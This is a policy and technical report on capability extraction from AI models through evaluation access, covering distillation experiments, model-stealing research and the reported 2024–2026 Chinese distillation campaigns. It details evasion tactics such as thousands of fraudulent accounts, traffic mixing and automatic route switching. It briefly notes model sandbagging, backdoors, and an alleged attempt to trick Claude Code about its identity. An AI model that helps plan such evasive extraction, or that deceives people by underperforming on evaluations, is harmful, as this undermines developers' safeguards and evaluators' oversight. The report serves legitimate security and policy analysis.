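# Capability extraction through evaluation access: distillation, model stealing and weight proliferation

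## What a foreign evaluator is given, and what it could take home

Capability extraction means using access to an AI model to acquire its abilities rather than measure them. A developer can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. It can also try to work out the other model's internal numbers from its outputs, or get a copy of the whole model. Each of these methods requires some access, as does any serious test of what a model can do. This overlap matters most when the tester works for a rival state, because a government that lets a rival examine its country's best models may be helping that rival build equally good ones.

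Governments nonetheless have reasons to want such tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries might evaluate each other's models to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly, or to check a claim about a particular model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give an example of a rule that would need checking: developers would have to measure how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it at scale. A state that doubts its rival's honesty is unlikely to accept the rival's own report of the results.

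The United States and China have so far announced a more modest arrangement, a new dialogue on "superintelligence" in which they will share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

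Countries can share testing methods without giving each other access to their models, but even this carries some risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that a technique for drawing out a model's best performance in a test can also be used to improve the model. Their example is "think step by step", a prompt that some developers have since built into their systems. Joint testing can expose more, because it may require privileged access to the models themselves. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on research into verification or shared protocols.

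Here, the evaluator is the party that tests the model, usually for a foreign state under an agreement. The owner is the developer together with the state that protects it. How much the evaluator could take home depends on which parts of the model's workings the owner lets it see.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called the softmax then turns them into probabilities:

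p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer set by training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after the words "The kettle is" the model gave "hot" a logit of 3, "full" a logit of 2 and "broken" a logit of 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5, so the probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Somebody who can read only the answers will see "broken" about once in 28 queries, and will need roughly 340 queries to estimate its probability with a standard error of one percentage point. If they can also read the probabilities, they get all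 three from a single query.

An evaluator worried about a rare but dangerous answer would much prefer the second position. So would a rival training a student model, because a full set of probabilities carries more information about the teacher than one drawn word does. Developers that release these probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. In the example they are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, which are the logits minus 3.35. Log-probabilities therefore reveal the model's raw scores except for one unknown constant subtracted from all of them, and researchers have used such outputs to recover part of a commercial model.

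### Three depths of access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities, or limited fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes in turning text into logits) and the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the result.

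In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three access levels by combining these depths with two other things an evaluator needs, information and time. They wrote with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't spell out what that is.

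| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release; snapshots from earlier in training; versions without training to refuse harmful requests; reasoning traces; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; a list of safeguards and figures on how well the filters work | At least 20 business days |
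| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the software draws tokens, log-probabilities, and the filters' responses | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus logits, activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator specifies, and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data, the way the developer selected it, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

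AL1 gives an evaluator more than the label "black-box" suggests. The evaluator never looks inside the model, but can read the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer and can question a version that does not refuse. Companies have often given evaluators less than this, at least in time. For example, two outside groups had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues still think companies could clearly provide AL2. AL3 was untested when they wrote in January 2026, since no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights the developer kept private.

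They also rate the security risk of AL2 as low, but that judgement does not easily apply to a treaty. The safeguards they rely on include non-disclosure agreements and the separation of duties among an evaluator's staff. These work because a testing firm can be sued and wants to be hired again, whereas a foreign state has less to fear from a lawsuit or the loss of future work.

### Why evaluators ask for more depth

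The case for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a tester who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter. Such testers have repeatedly missed jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Gradients let the tester search systematically for a damaging input. Activations can show what a model represents internally, regardless of what it writes. Fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities that ordinary questions do not reach.

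In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They argue that it keeps proprietary technology closed, that one test can serve many systems, and that the evidence indisputably comes from the system itself. They compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test. Once the auditor has set the claim to be tested and the tolerable error rates, it can work out how much further access the evidence requires. They accept that black-box access will sometimes be insufficient and may have to be supplemented, for example with log-probabilities, but they consider full access to the development process often unnecessary.

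The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit has to establish. One of Cen and Alur's main cases is a New York City law on bias in automated hiring tools, where the auditor compares outcomes across groups and the relevant behaviour shows up in ordinary use. A treaty evaluator, however, may have to establish that a dangerous ability is absent from a model whose owner would gain by hiding it. Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance, by the developer or by the model itself, among the unsolved problems of evaluation, and they expect that effective tests may require fine-tuning or access to internals. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, because a poor score on a black-box test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability when somebody had a reason to lower the score.

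An evaluator can inspect a model in depth without having a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can indirectly run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. For instance, the model might stay on the owner's servers while the evaluator sends it instructions through a controlled interface. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement permits every attack, interpretability method and form of fine-tuning that full white-box access permits.

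### Behaviour, parameters and the model itself

An evaluator trying to extract a model's capabilities could take home three things. The least exact is the model's behaviour, which the evaluator copies by saving the model's answers and training a student model on them to perform similarly. The evaluator could also use precise outputs to calculate the exact values of some of the model's internal parameters. Or it could take the file of weights and run the model on its own computers, without further contact with the owner.

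Behaviour, parameters and weights differ in value and in how the owner can protect them. An evaluator can copy behaviour from the answers that a test must produce, so the owner can limit the copying but cannot stop it without ending the test. The evaluator can infer parameters from precise numerical outputs, which the owner can often withhold or make less precise. The evaluator gets the weights only if somebody hands them over or steals them.

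Researchers who study model stealing distinguish two standards of success for copies built from queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy as how often the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity as how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. If the original gets 90 out of 100 questions right, a copy that repeats all 100 of its answers has perfect fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy, while a copy that gets every question right has perfect accuracy and 90 per cent fidelity.

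Which standard matters depends on the copyist's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the copyist wants a good model without the cost of developing one, from reconnaissance, where it wants a replica on which to prepare attacks against the original. A thief needs accuracy, but fidelity matters for reconnaissance because an input that fools a faithful replica is more likely to fool the original too. A rival state could want both a capable model for its own use and a replica for preparing attacks on the systems its adversary relies on.

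A high-fidelity copy of a model is hard to extract through queries. No one can recover the exact weights from answers alone, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the numbers feeding into a unit and halving the numbers leaving it doesn't change the outputs. The best possible copy is a functionally equivalent model, which agrees with the original on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues extracted such copies of small two-layer networks. They also proved that some networks are impractical to extract because they respond to only a tiny fraction of inputs. If each number in the input can take p values, extracting such a network can take on the order of p^k queries even when it is only 3k units wide. With 256 possible values, as in an ordinary digital image, and k equal to 10, that is about 10^24 queries for a network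 30 units wide. An honest evaluator limited to queries would need about as many to find a behaviour hidden in this way, which gives some mathematical support to the case for deeper access.

Training a copy on the original's outputs does not reproduce the original exactly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copyist had all of the original's training data and settings, yet the best replica reached only 93.4 per cent fidelity, because training either model involves some randomness.

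These limits should not reassure an owner very much. The experiments concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, which differ in many respects from large language models. More importantly, the limits apply to fidelity, and a rival that wants a model able to write software or design experiments does not need to reproduce the original's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call accuracy the easiest of the goals they consider, and they pursued it successfully against an image classifier that its developer had trained on a billion proprietary images.

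### How a treaty evaluator differs from a customer

Much of the evidence about extraction comes from companies that bought access to commercial models or from researchers who used public interfaces. A treaty evaluator differs from both in some ways that make extraction easier and others that make it harder.

A foreign evaluator is in some respects easier to control than a rival posing as a customer. The owner knows who the evaluator is, whereas such a rival, as in the distillation campaigns against American models, has good reason to conceal its identity. The agreement with the evaluator can also fix the number of queries in advance. Charnock and colleagues describe the tools that other industries use with outside auditors: accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each task requires, and records of who connected and what they did. With such records, an owner can compare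 the evaluator's questions with the tests it said it would run. Ten thousand requests for worked solutions in mathematics, for example, would be suspicious in an assessment of biological risk. But the owner cannot use the records to recover answers the evaluator already has, and its main remedy against a state is to stop cooperating.

The evaluator also gets access that no customer has. Even at AL1, it may query a model months before rivals could buy access, with the filters switched off and the refusals trained out. At the higher levels, it may also learn how the developer chose its training data, which could save a competitor much trial and error regardless of what happens to the model's outputs. The evaluator also has the backing of a state, which can afford the computing power to train a large student model on whatever its evaluators bring home, and whose intelligence services may already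 hold other useful information. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced state adversaries throughout, so they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough even for sealed testing, in which the evaluator would never handle the model directly.

It makes sense to judge the danger against what the rival could get anyway. If a model is already on sale, a treaty evaluator that asks the public version a modest number of questions gains little beyond what an ordinary subscription provides. An unreleased model has no public version for comparison, so the owner has to consider how much a rival could learn from the test answers alone.

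## How much of a model's output another model needs to learn from it

Published distillation experiments have used between 817 and about 800,000 training examples, and their results appear to conflict. Some student models improved greatly after a thousand examples, while others gained almost nothing on standard tests from a hundred times as many. The students' abilities before training explain much of this difference.

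### Training a student on a teacher's text

The copyist starts with a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems, and sends each one to the teacher, often several times. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for a teacher that gives the copyist nothing except text. Each sample pairs some reasoning with an answer. The copyist filters or edits the samples, for instance by discarding wrong answers, and then trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. The training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

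L = −Σ_t log P_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's text, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and P_S is the probability the student gives to y_t. The loss is low when the student is likely to write the teacher's text.

A copyist who can read the teacher's full probabilities can instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

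KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / s_i)

The teacher assigns token i the probability p_i, and the student assigns it s_i. The divergence is zero when p_i = s_i for every token i.

In the earlier example, the teacher continued "The kettle is" with "hot", "full" or "broken" at 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Suppose the student's probabilities are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, which makes the KL divergence about 0.12. A copyist with only text sees one word, most likely "hot". Training on that word raises the student's probability for "hot" and lowers the other two, although "full" should also rise. With enough samples such errors average out, because the expected cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. Training on sampled text therefore moves the student toward the same probabilities as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but it takes many samples to approximate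 the correction for every word that the full probabilities provide at once.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, commercial interfaces do not expose enough information for this, so most of what people now call distillation is training on sampled text. Researchers who have the teacher's weights can still use its probabilities. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the teacher on 536,258 existing chat records. This gave 905.7 million token positions at which a student could learn from the teacher's probabilities, without the teacher having to write any of the text.

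### Teachers as graders and task writers

A teacher can also help by grading the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes a version with 16 answers per question. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the adjusted scores are about +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones.

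A program can check a mathematics answer against a known solution, but it cannot easily judge an essay. To grade answers that are hard to check automatically, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them in pairs. DeepSeek collected four judgments for each pair, randomly varying the order of the answers, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. It then trained a grading model on these pairs, which could score any number of new answers without using V3 again. DeepSeek owned both models, but someone trying to copy another developer's model could collect judgments from it in the same way. Because a judgment can be a single word, limiting only the amount of text an evaluator receives would do little to prevent this.

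A teacher model can also write training tasks. DeepSeek had collected 7,655 competitive programming problems without their original test cases, so it used another of its models to write programs that generate test cases. It discarded the cases that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed faulty solutions. A student model can train on such tasks indefinitely without further access to the teacher.

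### The experiments of 2023

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, gave 175 human-written pairs of instructions and responses to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it generate 52,000 more. They used these to train LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' responses to requests such as writing an email, without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the trained LLaMA model's response in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

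That test measured which response people preferred on a small set of everyday requests, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged its limits. Their student model also gave the wrong capital for Tanzania.

Later that year Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, examined this kind of success more closely. They trained student models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and programming, however, training on more of this output improved scores little and sometimes lowered them, while larger students did steadily better.

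The student models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), a later version of the study, reports how often a student used a list where ChatGPT had used one. The rate rose from 13 per cent before training to 81 per cent after it, close to the 83 per cent for a second attempt by ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. The crowd workers often missed the factual errors in these confident answers.

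Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. The same researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-weight student scored 20 on that test before any imitation, 15 after training on general conversations and 27 after training on the 6,000 targeted examples. ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted set closed 7 points of an 11-point gap. The researchers concluded in 2023 that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would require either an "unwieldy amount" of imitation data or a better base model, the model the student starts from.

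### Reasoning from a thousand examples, or 800,000

By early 2025, copyists had better student models to start from and teacher models that wrote out long reasoning before answering. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a Gemini model from Google as the teacher and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the student. They trained the student on 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning and answers, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Before training, the student solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. After training, it solved 15, and it solved 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

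The choice of examples mattered. The researchers picked the 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality from a pool of 59,029, and the student trained on them solved 15 of the 30 problems. A student trained on 1,000 random examples from the pool solved 11. Training on the whole pool took more than 50 times as much computing and produced a student that solved 16, but a difference of one problem in 30 is too small to be meaningful.

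*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same student on 817 problems and raised its AIME score from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent. The starting score is lower than the 8 out of 30 in *s1* because the two teams sampled the student's answers differently. *LIMO* is a less pure case of distillation, since the solutions came from people as well as from several models, including R1. But in a side experiment, the student trained only on R1's solutions to 500 past AIME problems and still reached 51.5 per cent.

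DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using a far larger set of 804,745 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and programming, and came from an intermediate version of R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, says the smaller models learned from R1's probabilities, but Muennighoff and colleagues report ordinary fine-tuning on text, which fits the data DeepSeek describes.

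Muennighoff and colleagues compared the R1 student with other models of about the same size. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without "Wait" | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
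| Sky-T1 | QwQ | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Most of the improvement on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond came from the first thousand examples. Larger sets from R1 continued to improve AIME scores, but the rows differ in more than size. For example, R1 was a stronger teacher than Gemini, scoring 79.8 per cent on AIME against Gemini's 60.

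The number of training examples also understates how many queries a copyist makes to the teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues queried Gemini on all 59,029 questions before they chose 1,000. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. Model owners can therefore expect a copyist to need many more answers than end up in the training set, at least the first time. The chosen questions can then be reused with another teacher. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 researchers later replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's in a new version of their dataset. A rival who already had a good list of 1,000 questions could get answers to them with 1,000 queries.

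### Whether distillation brings out ability or adds it

The amount of text cannot explain why s1 succeeded where the imitators of ChatGPT had failed. R1's solutions to mathematics problems average about 6,100 tokens. If Gemini's were about as long, the s1 set contained about 6 million tokens, and Gudibande and colleagues used up to 25 times as much. But their data was mostly ordinary conversation, and they tested for facts and skills that it seldom covered. The s1 set consisted of difficult problems with the reasoning written out, which generally teaches a student model more than answers alone, and s1 was tested on similar problems.

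The two teams also started from very different student models. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that theirs had already been exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The thousand examples would then only have activated an ability it already had. They call this a hypothesis, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the s1 result as revealing that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights". Gudibande and colleagues had reached a similar view from the opposite result. They thought a modest amount of fine-tuning helps a model use its knowledge but adds little to it, so imitation could not much improve a student with far less knowledge than ChatGPT.

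A student that improves a lot from a small set of examples is probably learning to work through a problem at length and check its steps, using mathematics it already has. The most direct evidence comes from LIMO, in which Ye and colleagues gave the same training on 817 examples to two Alibaba models with the same architecture and number of weights. The newer model had better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and programming. It scored 57.1 per cent on AIME and 94.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 10 and 60.4 per cent for the older model. The examples included no problems in Chinese, yet the newer model's score on Chinese-language questions from China's college entrance examination rose from 72.1 to 81 per cent. The s1 student also improved a lot, although a grading model judged only 53.6 per cent of the answers in its 1,000 training examples correct.

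Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Muennighoff and colleagues had the untrained student answer each question 64 times and took its most common answer, but it still did worse than the trained one. Asking more often was therefore not enough to bring out the ability, although correct answers may have been among the 64 without being the most common. Ye and colleagues do not report what the older model scored before training, so its gain is unknown. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, suspect that a smaller model from the same family as the newer models had already been optimised for MATH500. Its score on that test fell from 71.2 to 61 per cent when they trained it on R1's answers without the reasoning. If they are right, part of this latent ability may be familiarity with a particular test.

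Large sets are also supposed to add ability the student lacked. The R1 result suggests that they do, but it is hard to interpret because DeepSeek changed the teacher and the selection of examples along with the number. In other experiments, more examples did not always help. Ye and colleagues' student scored 50.2 per cent on AIME after training on 114,000 R1 examples that other researchers had assembled, but 57.1 per cent after training on their own 817. The full s1 pool did little better than its best thousand examples. This may be because the s1 student was already close to its teacher, Gemini, and had little left to gain from more of its text. The student solved 17 of the 30 problems with the help of "Wait", and Gemini solved 18.

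*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) isolates the effect of quantity better. A specialist model wrote reasoning and answers for chemistry tasks, and the researchers kept the 360,000 examples that were complete and correct. They then trained student models on sets that grew in steps of 50,000. The score on those tasks rose from 19.3 with 50,000 examples to 32.5 with all 360,000, and it had not levelled off. Scores on related tests hardly changed, and scores on less related tests fell a little.

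Small sets of examples can thus bring out a lot of ability in a student with good pretraining, at least in mathematics, where nearly all the evidence lies. Large sets can keep improving a student at a narrow task for a long time. None of these experiments gave a weak model the broad knowledge of a strong one. The R1 students' scores suggest that a good teacher and 800,000 examples cannot make up for a student's small size. On AIME, students with 32, 14, 7 and 1.5 billion weights scored 72.6, 69.7, 55.5 and 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad capabilities.

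### States with strong and weak base models

A limit of a few thousand answers may not prevent developers in a state with strong base models from learning a useful skill from them, but such a state also needs the answers less. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by reinforcement learning from its own base model, without examples from any teacher. Software checked the final answers and the layout, and the AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. A good set of examples from a foreign model could save much of that computing. It could help most with a skill that the state's developers do not yet have their own methods to train, because in such cases a little distilled data can produce very large gains, according to Interconnects.

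Improving a leading model across many skills takes far more output. A developer at that level has already done the equivalent of s1, and Interconnects considers 150,000 samples barely enough for a serious experiment. For comparison, one stage of training for Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion tokens of examples, and Interconnects suggests that ten times as much would be reasonable. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to write its own answers. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, but doubts that this is enough to offset a rival's tenfold advantage in computing.

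A state with weak base models would gain little general ability from a few thousand assorted answers. The 2023 results suggest that its model would sound more like the teacher without knowing much more. Answers on a single subject are more of a concern, because the 6,000 targeted examples improved a weak student's score where a much larger general set had lowered it. A test for dangerous abilities would also concentrate its questions on a few subjects, such as biological weapons. An owner who counts only the total number of answers would miss the difference between general and targeted sets.

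A state with weak models of its own need not be held back for long, however, because it can start from someone else's. The s1 researchers worked mainly at American universities, and their student was a model whose weights Alibaba had released. When a model's owner estimates what an evaluator's government could do with a set of answers, it should assume that the student will be the best open model available, whichever country made it.

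## The distillation campaigns against American models, 2024 to 2026

American companies and officials accuse six Chinese AI developers of sending millions of queries to American models in order to train their own. These are the largest known attempts to extract capabilities through queries alone. The two sides had no agreement, and the queries mostly broke the American companies' rules, so the campaigns give some idea of how much a rival will collect without an agreed limit. The developers' gains are much harder to establish.

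### Reports from the American companies

DeepSeek was the first company to come under suspicion. In 2024, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other software query its models. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

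OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. According to the policy site Lawfare, Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed of the three accounts, attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese developers, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

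| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grades for answers; replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
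| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding in long tasks; using and coordinating software tools | Request data and network infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but it used Claude in several ways. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

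Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

All three companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' ordinary requests. If Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would be normal for a programmer who uses Claude every day. Anthropic says the pattern became clear only across accounts, when hundreds of them sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

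In June 2026 Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter to two senators. The letter said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. Quartz (2026) reported that the letter called this the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, adds up Anthropic's two disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and gets at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts.

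These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China. It described its evidence in February without publishing the underlying records. Other evidence confirms that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Both papers describe training for which fake accounts would be useful,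 but neither is evidence that such accounts were used.

### The American government's advisory

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memorandum that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese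 government's knowledge.

The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that StepFun used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4. They also say that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

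The agencies also describe how the companies kept costs and risks down. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a provider blocked one route to a model, software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers they collected, in case a provider had deliberately made them less useful, as the agencies advise providers to do with suspected distillers.

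Their boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies wanted the data but little evidence of how much they gained from it.

The dates in the account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not released until August and September 2025. Most of the others came out after R1's first release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The dating may just be careless, but the list is weak evidence that R1's original success came from distillation.

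### China's replies and the legal position

The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's Foreign Ministry did reply, urging the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to the country's own technological strength.

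A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the agencies provided no evidence for their accusations.

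Chinese critics also point out that Americans build on Chinese models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the American company behind the programming tool Cursor launched in March 2026. Outside developers noticed an internal name in the model's responses that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder then admitted that Cursor had started from that model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that other prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

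The comparison is fair as a defence of distillation, but it leaves out permission. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, whereas Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases its definition of the offence on this difference. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) limits the term "adversarial distillation" to large-scale extraction for a foreign adversary through unauthorised access, for example with false credentials. Neither Chinese ministry addressed the fake accounts in the statements that Chan and the Global Times reported.

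Chinese officials were somewhat more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne.

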